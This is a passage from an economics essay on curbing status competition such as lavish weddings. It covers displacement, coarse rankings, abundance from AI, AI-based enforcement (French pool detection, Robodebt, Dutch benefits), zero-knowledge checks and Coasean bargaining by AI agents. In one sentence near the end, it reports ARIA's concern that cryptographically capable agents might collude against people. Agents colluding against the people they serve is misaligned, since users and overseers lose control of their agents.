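To judge a limit, researchers therefore have to measure everything people might switch to. The study of South Korea's tutoring curfews came close, since it also covered other kinds of tutoring. The Tajik wedding surveys compared weddings only with other ceremonies, so they can't show how much of the money saved was spent on cars.

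Status competition can move from one kind of spending to another through fashion, without any law. The IEA's *Conspicuous consumption in the twenty-first century*, by the economist Ryan Murphy, argues that educated Westerners now show status by rejecting flashy goods in favour of pursuits that take money or time, such as studying literature, travelling to places without a McDonald's and finding obscure bands. Murphy thinks elites will always regard their own pursuits as deserving, so a tax on conspicuous consumption will fall on whatever the previous generation used to show status. This is a strong objection to taxing a list of luxuries. It is weaker against Frank's tax on total spending, which would cover the flights without anyone having to decide why people took them, though it would not cover the time people spend looking for bands.

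### Weakening the wish or closing the contest

A cap ends one contest without reducing people's desire for status. A society could instead try to weaken that desire, rank people less precisely, give them more rankings to do well in, or steer them towards contests that benefit others.

Weakening the wish for status is attractive because it would work on every contest at once. The wish need not disappear, as long as rank is worth less to each family than the extra 6,000 that a lavish wedding costs. But the wish seems deep-rooted. *A world without work?* (Alfano and Maffettone, 2025) cites a large review of psychological research that concluded that people in all cultures want status for its own sake and that having it affects their health and well-being. The paper adds that high-status people get better treatment, so caring about status can be a sensible way to protect oneself. A government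 that changed what people want would also interfere with them far more than one that limited the flowers at their weddings.

Closing a contest is easier, since a legislature can do it, and the table shows that this can save money even if another contest opens. The best argument against closing a contest is that the new one may be nastier. The writer Rob Henderson would rather see ambitious people chase expensive cars and handbags than volunteer as thought police. *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society*, a 2024 paper, models people who can gain status by creating wealth or by fighting over existing wealth. In the model, whether a stronger concern for status increases the fighting depends partly on how secure property is. A cap on spending might therefore do more harm where the alternative to a big wedding is a feud or a political vendetta.

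### Ranking people less precisely

Schools can replace marks with pass or fail, and universities can admit qualified applicants by lottery. Xiao (2024), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, works out when such coarser rankings help the people being ranked. In the model, a person's status is the share of people ranked below them plus half the share tied with them. Average status is one half however fine the ranking is, but the effort people spend competing for status can vary a lot.

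Suppose the amount of effort students would give to move from the bottom of a ranking to the top is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the effort produces nothing else. In a strict ranking, the keenest students finish highest. A student who would give 60 finishes above 60 per cent of the others, and values that place at 36. Holding it takes 18 units of effort, enough that less keen students don't find it worthwhile to overtake, so the student is left with a net gain of 18. A lottery would give the same student a middle place on average, worth 30, for no effort.

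Even the most eager student does no better under the strict ranking than under the lottery. First place is worth 100, but winning it takes effort worth 50, which leaves 50, the same as the lottery gives.

Xiao finds that a lottery is best for participants on average unless a few of them are far keener or more able than the rest. In that case, a strict ranking is better on average, because it gives the top places to people who benefit much more from them. A strict ranking can also be better for society if the effort people put into competing is useful.

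The people who run contests may want the opposite of what participants want. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi's *Contests for Status* shows that when nobody is exceptional, an organisation gets the most effort by creating many grades of status. Xiao's students would prefer a lottery under the same conditions. An employer or school that benefits from people's effort is therefore a poor judge of how finely to rank them.

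### More rankings and more useful ones

If a hundred people all compete over wealth, one of them comes first, but if they divide evenly among ten pursuits, ten of them do. *Polycentric status contests* (2026) argues that markets tend to break up the most damaging hierarchies into competing ones, while governments often prop up a single hierarchy. A national exam that decides admission to every good university looks like an example of a government propping up a single hierarchy.

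In *At least you're likable*, Julia Willemyns uses the *Black Mirror* episode "Nosedive" to show what can happen without this variety. Everyone in the episode has a single score based on other people's ratings, so everyone tries to please in the same way.

More hierarchies don't raise people's average rank, though. The typical chess player still ranks in the middle of chess players, and gains only by caring more about chess than about money. Caring more about chess doesn't help a family get the rewards Frank points to, such as a place at a decent school, which go to families that outspend others.

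Redirection means accepting that people will compete and trying to make the competition useful, as with the school gifts in the table. In *Efficient status seeking* (1989), the economist Roger Congleton argued that status games differ in how they affect other people, which gives a community a reason to favour some games over others.

The fighter pilots show how well this can work. Their performance improved markedly as they approached a medal, fell once they had it, and improved again as they approached the next one. They also tried harder when their commanders introduced new medals. But each medal lost some prestige as less able pilots won it, so the commanders had a reason to keep inventing more. The effort was also useful to only one side of a war. Whoever designs a contest decides what counts as useful, and may benefit from it themselves.

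### When goods cost almost nothing

All these remedies assume that display uses up things people could otherwise enjoy. Advanced AI might make most of those things very cheap. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved nearly every practical problem. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about the book, notes that positional goods remain an exception, because only one person can come first in a contest, however good the technology is.

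According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, Bostrom regards some competition as a failure of coordination, because people who agreed to stop would have time for better things. Other competition, such as sport, is worth keeping for its own sake. The magazine notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. It adds that if machines do the work, people may have nothing better to do than compete, which weakens the case for limiting competition.

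Alfano and Maffettone imagine a machine that makes any good or service for free. At first only some people have one, and later everyone does. Then nobody can impress anyone with €870 Prada trainers, because anybody can make an identical pair. But a day still has only 24 hours, so people who want to stand out look for things that take up other people's time. People already pay more for handmade furniture, and some shirtmakers offer embroidered initials to make machine-made shirts look handmade. Since goods are free, people who want someone else's time have to exchange their own time for it, and work, wages and money all survive.

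Alfano and Maffettone consider this good news for employment, but it is less good for anyone hoping to end wasteful competition. Suppose each family in the wedding example hires the other for 100 hours to cook and play live music, purely for show. The weddings are equally impressive, so each family has worked 100 hours without gaining status over the other. Less of that time is wasted if they enjoy the work or the music.

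Alfano and Maffettone acknowledge that the argument fails if the machine can copy people too. A convincing imitation would cause a similar problem, because nobody could tell whose wedding had used real human time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that verified human involvement will become a luxury status symbol.

### What stays scarce

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas also expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where people pay partly for a human's involvement. This sector includes teaching, nursing and hospitality as well as crafts, so a lot of its work would be valuable even if nobody cared about rank.

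His experiments suggest that exclusivity is part of the attraction. People were willing to pay about twice as much for an identical product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not buy it. In another experiment, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made prints but only 21 per cent to the value of AI-generated ones.

The participants in the first experiment were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. If people pay to have what others can't, even in private, then school uniforms or a ban on posting wedding videos won't remove the whole motive. Sellers also have a reason to keep their products scarce.

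The economist Phil Trammell expects human services to take a much smaller share of spending. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that automation would soon give people all the yurts, yogurt and horse-like transport they could want, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

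The disagreement depends on whether people spend less on automated goods in total as those goods get cheaper. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026), automation raises owners' income from scarce things only if that spending falls. Suppose a family spends 50 on machine-made goods and 50 on a house in a good location, and the price of the goods halves. If the family buys half as many goods again, it spends 37.5 on them and has 62.5 left to bid for the house. Other families do the same, so house prices rise by a quarter and nobody gets a better location. If new inventions lead the family to buy three times as many goods as before, it spends 75 on them and has only 25 left for the house. Cheaper goods therefore intensify competition for scarce things only if people don't find enough other things to spend the money they save on.

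### Growth that leaves people worse off

Bosworth and Snower (2021), in *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare*, describe a way in which growth could do harm. In their model, people cooperate within a social group and compete for status with everyone outside it. Technology helps them produce goods faster but doesn't help them make friends faster, because friendship takes time. The size of a group is

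N = (α − λ) / (βπ(1 − γ))

where α is the value of relationships, λ is the output people lose by spending time on them, β is productivity, π is the pleasure of being ahead, and γ is the share of output that has nothing to do with status. If productivity doubles and nothing else changes, groups shrink by half.

As technology progresses, people gain more ordinary goods but lose relationships that benefited everyone in the group. They also get more status goods, but one person's gain in status is another's loss. If status goods are a large enough share of output, technical progress makes people worse off overall.

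Bosworth and Snower estimate that in Britain this would happen if status goods made up more than 36 per cent of output. They cite research that puts the share at 20 per cent or more of consumption. But their figures don't produce this threshold. Their formula gives the minimum safe value of γ as the product of two numbers, which work out at 1.42 and 1.375. The product is 1.95, not the 0.64 they report. Since γ can't exceed 1, a minimum of 1.95 would mean that growth always does harm. The estimate therefore can't be used to judge how close any country is to the threshold.

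The mechanism is still plausible, but it depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that people don't compete with members of their own group, but Frank thinks they compare themselves mainly with those close to them. The second is that better technology draws people away from their friends. AI that took over people's jobs could instead give them more time together, though they might spend that time making handmade goods for one another's weddings. Bosworth and Snower recommend strengthening communities rather than stopping technical progress, and suggest taxing luxury goods or letting companies copy them freely.

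### Whether abundance softens rivalry

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of technology, is more hopeful. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argues that the prospect of enormous growth makes fighting over shares less tempting. Suppose two rivals each hold half of a fixed stock of resources and value resources logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same. Raising one rival's share from 50 to 90 per cent is worth ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, to that rival, and it comes at the other's expense.

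If the stock is about to grow a thousandfold, an equal split gives each side ln(1,000), or about 6.9, and seizing 90 per cent adds only 0.59. If a side that tries and fails would end up with no more than it started with, even an 8 per cent chance of failure makes the equal split the better choice. Drexler thinks the temptation to seize more would be even weaker in practice, because most people care more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a huge windfall.

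This is a good argument about resources, but the supply of rank can't grow a thousandfold. Drexler accepts that concern for relative status limits his argument, though he thinks great wealth would help to some degree because even people far behind the richest could live very well. That would make losing a status race less frightening, but it wouldn't necessarily make the race less wasteful. A race that uses up a fifth of everyone's income sets each person back about 0.22 on his logarithmic scale, whether they are poor or a thousand times richer. Drexler also says a desire for power over others would remain a problem.

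Abundance could even make some agreements harder to reach. In the earlier example of a rich family that always had the best wedding, the neighbours could pay it 3,000 to accept a limit. If machines made everything for free, 3,000 would buy nothing the family lacked. The neighbours would have to offer something still scarce, such as their time or admiration.

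## Monitoring by AI

Neighbours who persuade a rich family to hold a plain wedding still need to know whether the family does so. Governments have relied on informers and tailors to check compliance, and Tajikistan sends police to count the guests. AI systems could do much of this checking more cheaply by analysing payment records, photographs and social media posts. Cheaper detection would make a limit easier to enforce and could allow smaller fines, but a system that watches every family will also accuse some that did nothing wrong.

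### Detection and the size of the fine

Suppose a family gains G by breaking an agreement, the enforcer detects a breach with probability p, and the fine is F. Breaking the agreement then costs pF on average, so a family that cares only about the money will comply if

pF ≥ G

In the wedding example, a family gains 2,000 by holding a lavish wedding, whatever its neighbours do. The smallest fine that deters the family is therefore 2,000 divided by the chance of detection.

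| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 4,000 |
| 80% | 2,500 |
| 100% | 2,000 |

At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the fine is twice the price of the lavish wedding. Many families couldn't pay it, so it deters them less than the formula implies. It is also arbitrary, because nine out of ten families that break the limit pay nothing and the tenth pays 20,000. At an 80 per cent chance, most families that break the limit pay, and each pays an eighth as much.

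The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government can save money by raising fines and catching fewer people, because a higher fine costs almost nothing while catching more people means paying for more police. AI weakens this argument by making detection cheap, but a government may still choose harsh penalties. A Tajik restaurant owner who livestreamed his own birthday meal was easy to catch, and a court still fined him about three years' average pay.

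A single fixed fine also won't deter everybody. If a very rich family values outshining the neighbours at 30,000 and a lavish wedding costs an extra 6,000, the family gains 24,000. At 80 per cent detection, the fine would have to be 30,000 to offset that gain. If it were only 2,500, the family would still hold the lavish wedding.

### Accusing the wrong families

Suppose a town holds 1,000 weddings a year, and 50 of them exceed the cap. An AI system catches 95 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other weddings. On average, it correctly flags 47.5 weddings (0.95 × 50) and wrongly flags 19 (0.02 × 950). About 29 per cent of its roughly 67 flags are therefore false, even though the system classifies about 98 per cent of all weddings correctly.

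The proportion of accusations that are false rises if the cap works. If only 10 families break it, the system makes 9.5 correct accusations and 19.8 false ones, so about two-thirds of the families it accuses are innocent.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a family that obeys may be fined anyway. If the enforcer fines innocent families with probability q, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q)F ≥ G. With p at 95 per cent, a q of 2 per cent raises the smallest fine that deters only from 2,105 to 2,151, but a q of 50 per cent would raise it to 4,444.

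The innocent families would benefit most from keeping the fine small. The 19 families would lose 380,000 in total if the fine were 20,000 each, compared with 47,500 if it were 2,500 each.

A second check can remove most of the false accusations. Suppose an official examines the 67 flagged weddings and clears nine in ten of the innocent families, but also one in twenty of the guilty ones. About 47 accusations remain, of which about two are false, and the official has examined 67 weddings instead of 1,000. But the check helps only if the official can get information the system didn't have, such as receipts.

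### What each design can see

An enforcer could collect records of everyone's payments and their images in one place, leave the monitoring to social media platforms, or use a check that reveals only whether a family exceeded the limit.

| Design | What it observes | What it misses | What it reveals about families that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central collection** | Bank payments, registered property, guests and cars in photographs | Cash, gifts, borrowed goods | Their finances and much of their private life |
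| **Platform moderation** | Whatever people post | Anything they show only in person, and what it cost | Little beyond what they posted |
| **Local or cryptographic check** | Whether recorded spending exceeded the limit | Spending that nobody recorded | Only that they complied |

All three have trouble measuring quality. Two families can each spend 4,000 on a wedding, but the one with a cousin who is a chef and a friend who lends them a villa can have a more lavish one. An AI system could estimate from photographs how lavish each wedding looked, but someone would first have to decide what counts as lavish, as Florence's lawmakers did when they wrote rules about buttons.

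### Cars, yachts and swimming pools

Italy already has much of the system needed to collect data centrally. Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante testo unico delle disposizioni legislative* (2026), a draft code that the government sent to parliament in June, restates rules mostly from 1973. They provide for a national register of tax returns and any other information that could matter for tax. People's tax numbers must appear on their electricity, phone, water and gas contracts, and on registrations of cars, boats and aircraft.

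Italy's tax authorities have also used an "income meter", or *redditometro*, to check whether people's spending on things such as cars, homes, boats and travel was consistent with their declared income. According to ANSA (2024), the meter dated from 2015 and went out of use in 2018, and a deputy minister revived it in May 2024. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni then suspended it after a row in her coalition. She said she wanted to catch people who declare no income but holiday on a yacht, without harassing ordinary people.

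The government then restricted the meter to large cases. Il Sussidiario's *Cambia il redditometro* says the tax office could act only if the income it inferred exceeded the declared income by at least 20 per cent and by about €69,700. In June 2026, Zazoom's *Lotta all'evasione addio al redditometro*, a summary of a newspaper report, said that Italy had abolished the meter, which had raised only about €400,000 in its last year. But in July, Informazione Fiscale's *Redditometro* still described it as one of the tax office's tools. The name may mean different things in the two accounts. Di Vita's *Dal redditometro all'evasometro, sempre la stessa rima* points out that abolishing the meter need not stop the tax office from inferring income from spending.

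The small sum is weak evidence of whether the method works, because the high threshold left few cases. The head of the tax agency, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Said and contradicted*, called the meter a residual tool for people who file no return but spend heavily. Enforcing a wedding cap would require monitoring the ordinary families whom Meloni promised to leave alone, since they are the ones competing. Inferences from spending can also be wrong when a relative or old savings paid for the car, and Di Vita objects that such methods leave the taxpayer to prove where the money came from.

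France has had more success by looking for something that is visible from the air. A report by the lower house of its parliament, the Assemblée nationale, describes how the tax office finds swimming pools that owners haven't declared:

1. Aircraft photograph the whole country every three years, in enough detail to show objects 25 centimetres across.
2. An algorithm traces the outlines of buildings and pools.
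3. Software compares the outlines with what owners have declared.
4. An official checks every mismatch.
5. If the pool is real and taxable, the tax office asks the owner to declare it.

In a trial in nine departments that began in 2021, the French tax office found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and recovered €10 million. It then extended the project to all of mainland France, contacted more than 120,000 owners and expected about €40 million more. The whole project's budget is about €35 million, so it should pay for itself.

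More than 60 per cent of the algorithm's detections are false. It mistakes farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools, and sometimes assigns a pool to the house next door. The tax office chose a lenient setting because a stricter one would have missed real pools. The errors do little harm, since an official throws out the false detections before the office acts. The penalties are also mild. Owners owe at most four years of the tax and may have to pay a €150 fine.

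Some disputes remain even when the photograph is clear. A pool is taxable only if moving it would mean demolishing it, so officials often have to discuss the case with the owner. Some owners had believed a builder who said the pool wouldn't be taxable. Since 2024 the tax office has also been using the project to find undeclared buildings of every kind, and it planned to reach the last third of the country in 2026.

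French tax officials now use AI to choose more than half of their checks, according to *Bilan du contrôle fiscal* (2026), the annual results of the tax office, DGFiP. In 2025, remote offices working from AI-supplied information closed 29,704 simple files on individuals, and 77 per cent of these ended in a tax charge. The other 23 per cent did not, though some of the people involved presumably had to answer questions.

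Critics doubt that data-matching catches the people who owe the most. A speaker in the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale cited a 2023 finding by the national audit court that data-matching produced 44 per cent of tax checks but less than 14 per cent of the duties and penalties. This is a serious criticism of a system for catching large-scale evaders, but it matters less for a wedding cap, because most breaches would be small.

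### Debts that people had to disprove

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a bad inference can do even without advanced AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. It often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The tax record shows 26,000, which averages 1,000 a fortnight over the year. The claimant honestly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but now appears to have hidden 1,000 every fortnight. The government told people to prove otherwise, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier.

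In 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It had pursued more than 400,000 people on this basis, and had to cancel debts of about A$1.7 billion. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A more powerful model would not have fixed the problem, because an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money. Bank records can mislead in the same way, since a large payment in the month of a wedding might be for a new roof.

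The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why a score was high. The authority treated minor mistakes as fraud and demanded the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still compensating them.

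In both the French and the Dutch systems, officials checked the computer's work. A French official can look at the photograph and see a tarpaulin, but a Dutch official had only a number. Mistakes also had far worse consequences for the Dutch parents. Anyone enforcing a wedding cap should therefore follow the French example by showing officials and families the evidence, accepting the burden of proving a breach, and keeping the penalty small.

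The Dutch case also shows that errors may fall mostly on one group. Suppose that 190 of the 950 families that obey the wedding cap belong to a minority whose traditional weddings look lavish in photographs. If the system wrongly flags 6 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else, it still makes 19 false accusations, an average error rate of 2 per cent. But the minority, who are a fifth of the families, receive 60 per cent of the false accusations.

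### Wealth displays on Chinese social media

China's internet regulator has targeted displays of wealth rather than the spending itself. NBC Bay Area's *China is banning ‘wealth-flaunting' behavior on social media* reports that in April 2024 the regulator announced a campaign against influencers who show off luxurious lives to attract followers. In an earlier round, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, removed more than 2,800 videos and punished nearly 4,000 accounts, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok sister app Douyin removes thousands of accounts for flaunting wealth*.

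On 15 May 2024 the main platforms published their results. Douyin had removed 4,701 items and acted against 11 accounts, but sources disagree about the period. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Influencers Banned Amid ‘Money Worship’ Clampdown* gives it as the first half of May. Global Times' *Chinese social media vows to crack down on online content* (2024) gives it as 1 to 7 May, and Lim (2024) repeats those dates in *An influencer known as ‘China’s Kim Kardashian’ is kicked off social media*. Douyin therefore removed between about 310 and 670 items a day. Xiaohongshu removed 4,273 posts and closed 383 accounts in two weeks.

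A few days later, several famous accounts disappeared. One belonged to Wang Hongquanxing, who had more than four million followers and claimed that every outfit he wore outside his home was worth at least 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). The platforms said only that the influencers had broken community guidelines. China Daily reported that Douyin had muted another influencer, Bo Gongzi, and stopped him from gaining new followers.

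Nobody outside the platforms seems to know how much of the detection was automatic. Press reports say that the companies monitored their platforms and that the platform Weibo invited users to report violations, but they don't describe software that recognises displays of wealth. The campaign is therefore good evidence that platforms can remove such displays on a large scale, but not that AI can reliably identify them.

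The restrictions are still in force and have spread to other kinds of content. *Curbs put on influencers' behaviors* (Xu, 2026) reports that platforms had permanently closed more accounts that displayed wealth, or suspended them for long periods. In February 2026 the regulator began a month-long campaign that covered people who flaunted wealth under the guise of holiday shopping (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). In June the broadcasting regulator started a two-month campaign that covered wealth-flaunting in micro dramas, scripted shows with episodes a few minutes long (Li, 2026, *‘Distorted views’*). The internet regulator has also run a campaign against pessimistic posts (Global Voices, 2025, *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online*).

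Counts of deleted posts don't show whether anyone spent less or felt less pressure to keep up. Weng (2026), in *Why are China’s Most-followed Lifestyle Influencers Continuing to Disappear?*, reports that the market for personal luxury goods in mainland China shrank by 3 to 5 per cent in 2025, but a weak economy could explain the decline. Weng also finds that rich consumers increasingly prefer discretion, and that luxury is moving from public spaces into private ones. Moderators can't see what a host displays at a private dinner, where the guests may be the people the host most wants to impress.

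NBC Bay Area quotes one supporter of the campaign, Lyla Lai, who used to post about beauty to more than a million Douyin followers. She thinks that seeing so many apparently rich and happy people warps the minds of viewers who are unhappy with their own lives. If she is right, it hardly matters whether the wealth is real, because a rented sports car can make viewers feel as poor as one the influencer owns. She added that people also needed a stronger economy to feel fulfilled.

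Displays of wealth can also give the public useful information. Global Times describes a woman who boasted online that her family had more than 100 million yuan. The resulting scandal led the Communist Party to expel her grandfather, a retired transport official in Shenzhen, for serious violations of discipline and law. If a platform had quickly deleted the boast, it would have protected him.

### Checking a limit without seeing the spending

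Neighbours can check that a family kept to a cap on wedding spending without knowing what the family bought. The simplest private check is a program on the family's own phone that adds up the receipts and reports to them only whether the total is under 4,000. But the family controls the phone, so the neighbours have to trust that nobody has tampered with the program.

Cryptography can remove the need for some of that trust. One method works like this:

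1. The caterer, the florist and every other supplier each seal their price in a "commitment". If x is the price and r is a random number, the commitment is C = gˣhʳ, where g and h are fixed public values. The random number hides the price, and in a suitable number system nobody can feasibly find a different price that fits the same commitment.
2. The neighbours multiply the commitments together. Because the exponents add up, the result is a commitment to the total cost.
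3. The family, which knows the prices and the random numbers, produces a zero-knowledge proof that the total is no more than 4,000. Such a proof convinces the neighbours that the claim is true without revealing anything else.

The neighbours would never learn whether the family spent 3,900 or 900, or what it bought. Only a family that couldn't produce a proof would have to show anyone its receipts.

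The proof covers only the prices that suppliers recorded. A family could pay the band in cash, or a florist could record 700 for flowers that cost 3,000. The neighbours could require suppliers to register every wedding and could fine those who lied, much as Florence fined tailors. This would put pressure on a few businesses instead of every family, but would need occasional inspections.

Privacy also makes it harder to find out whether the limit is doing any good. If each family reveals only that its wedding cost less than 4,000, researchers can't tell whether the family spent the savings on a more expensive honeymoon. They would have to ask some families to volunteer their financial records.

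Guests could report some of the displays that payment records miss, such as a borrowed villa or extra flowers, because a display has to be visible to raise a family's standing. The neighbours could leave most families alone by checking receipts only after a guest complains, although a guest with a grudge could complain about a plain wedding.

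## Agreements negotiated and kept by AI agents

A cryptographic check can show that a family kept to a cap on wedding spending, but the families have to agree on the cap first. A whole town would struggle even to find out what everyone wants. If AI agents could negotiate for almost no money, people might reach agreements that are now too expensive to arrange.

### Coase's cattle

The idea that cheap bargaining can deal with externalities comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's farm. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3.

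If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, keeping the third steer costs $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, so the cattle-raiser gives up that $3 by keeping it. Either way, the steer is worth keeping only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

The same reasoning applies to weddings. Suppose a family is planning a wedding and its neighbours are holding a plain one. A lavish wedding is worth 2,000 to the family, but the neighbours would lose standing they value at 8,000. If families have a right to celebrate as they like, the neighbours could pay the family 3,000 to keep its wedding plain. If the neighbours have a right not to be outshone, the family would have to pay them at least 8,000 for permission, which isn't worth it. The wedding is plain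 under both rules, but the family is 3,000 richer under the first. If both families are planning weddings, they can promise each other to keep them plain, and neither has to pay.

All this assumes that bargaining is free. Coase pointed out that people have to find one another, explain their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps it. The costs of doing this, which economists call transaction costs, are often high enough to prevent the bargain.

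### A personal agent for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Each person would have an agent that learned their preferences and bargained with millions of other agents. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could ask a high price for letting a diesel truck onto the street, and the truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. Software could make thousands of deals a day, including deals over a few pence that nobody would hire a lawyer to negotiate.

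The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, they argue that agents could make it practical to use market rules that once demanded too much of people, such as matching workers with jobs using everyone's complete list of preferences. But making it easier to act also causes congestion, as when applicants use AI to flood employers with tailored cover letters. One person can also pose as many, for example by inventing the last three signatories to a wedding pact that needs ten. The economists leave open whether agents will make people better off overall.

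Who supplies the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A wedding-booking site that earns a commission has little reason to lend couples an agent that recommends a cap. The economist David Rothschild thinks people will eventually prefer agents they control. But he warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that large platforms could keep their power by restricting which agents can talk to one another.

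Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, has a programme of nearly £50 million to fund tools that would let agents make deals without relying on such a platform. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes an agent that would work out what its user wants to keep private, negotiate shared rules with other agents, choose a secure way to carry them out, and report back with evidence. ARIA also plans a physical arena in which agents will run small businesses and trade with one another. Competing teams will score points for completing tasks and keeping to their security rules, while other teams try to make them fail.

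The programme deliberately leaves the work of making agents capable and faithful to their users to the AI industry. ARIA also lists ways the programme's success could do harm. Agents that are good at cryptography might collude against people, and making the physical world easier to verify could also make surveillance easier.

### A pact among eleven families

Take the earlier example of eleven families, in which each lavish wedding costs every plain family 800 in standing. A conditional commitment among them could work like this:

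1. Each family privately tells its agent what cap it would accept and how many families would have to sign.
2. The agents look for the largest group whose terms are all compatible.
3. Each family in the group reads the agreement and deposits 3,000 with a third party. If too few pay by the deadline, everyone gets the money back and the cap binds nobody.
4. After each wedding, a monitoring system checks what the family spent. A family that kept to the cap gets its deposit back, and one that broke it loses the deposit.

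Suppose five families will sign if there are at least four signatories, three will sign if there are at least seven, two will sign if there are at least ten, and one refuses. The agents will find that ten can sign. Each signatory ends up at −4,800, compared with −10,000 if every wedding is lavish. The families might never have discovered this alone, because the two most demanding would have refused any smaller pact.

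The deposit then discourages families from breaking the agreement. If the system detects 80 per cent of breaches, a family that breaks the cap loses 2,400 of its deposit on average and gains 2,000, so cheating leaves it 400 worse off. The deposit no longer deters cheating if the detection rate falls below about 67 per cent, and wrongful accusations weaken the deterrent a little further.

A deposit means nobody has to chase a family for a fine, but a poor family may have to borrow the 3,000, while a very rich one might happily forfeit it. The families also have to decide where forfeited money goes. If it goes to the neighbours, they have a reason to make accusations, and if it goes to whoever runs the monitoring, that person has a reason to find breaches. A charity that none of them controls would be a safer choice.

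### Why honest families might still fail to agree

Families still have a reason to lie under this pact. Suppose one of the five easy-going families tells its agent that it will never sign. Only nine willing families remain, so the two that required ten drop out and seven sign. The family that lied holds a lavish wedding and ends up at −4,400, which is 400 better than if it had told the truth. If the other nine had all signed regardless, lying would have gained it 2,000. Conditions therefore reduce the gain from lying but don't necessarily eliminate it.

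Lying is a bigger problem when agreements involve payments. In the earlier example, neighbours could pay the rich family that always has the best wedding to accept a cap. Suppose the family knows the smallest payment it would accept and the neighbours know the largest they would make, but each side thinks the other's figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6,000. Both have a reason to lie about their figures, since the family wants more money and the neighbours want to pay less.

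*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. If either side may walk away, nobody outside contributes money, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, then some worthwhile deals will fail. The proof covers every possible set of rules because any outcome of strategic bargaining could also come from a procedure in which both sides report honestly to a mediator, and no such procedure completes every worthwhile deal under these conditions.

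With these figures, one of the best procedures is for both sides to name a price at the same time and, if the neighbours offer at least what the family asks, to settle on the midpoint. Suppose the family would accept 2,400 and the neighbours would pay 3,600. The family's best strategy is to ask for 3,100, and the neighbours' is to offer 2,900. Because the offer is below the asking price, they miss a deal that would have left them 1,200 better off together.

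Under this procedure, a deal happens only if the neighbours' figure exceeds the family's by at least 1,500. About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the less valuable ones, so the two sides lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain. An outsider could make every worthwhile deal happen by contributing 1,000 to each negotiation, but that is as much as the deals are worth on average.

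Faster agents don't change this, because the problem is what each side wants to hide, and a faithful agent would bluff for its user. The result doesn't apply if everybody knows that the neighbours would gain 14,000 and the rich family would lose 2,000, since a fixed price of 3,000 would then suit both. Garratt and Pycia also show, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, that two parties can sometimes trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if gaining or losing money changes what they are willing to pay.

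AI might make some bluffs harder. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that people could share sensitive information with a secure AI intermediary without disclosing it more widely. An intermediary that could see a family's past spending might notice an absurd claim. But bank records can't show how much a family would mind a plain wedding, and the family has no reason to volunteer an answer that costs it money.

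### When everybody has a veto

The problem is worse in large groups. Suppose a cap would be worth between 0 and 6,000 to each of a thousand families, or 3,000 on average, and compensating the people who lose from it would cost 2,000 per family. In total, the cap is worth 3 million and costs 2 million. But one family's answer will almost never decide whether the cap goes ahead, so each family has a reason to claim that the cap is worth very little to it, so that it pays very little. If most families do this, the agents can't collect the 2 million.

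George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved a general version of this in 1990. If everyone can refuse to take part, and the project costs more per person than the least interested person would pay, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, however worthwhile the project is. This is a serious objection to relying on voluntary bargains among millions of people. It applies less to a pact like the eleven families', which involves no compensation, but in a large town each family could again expect the pact to go ahead even if it didn't join.

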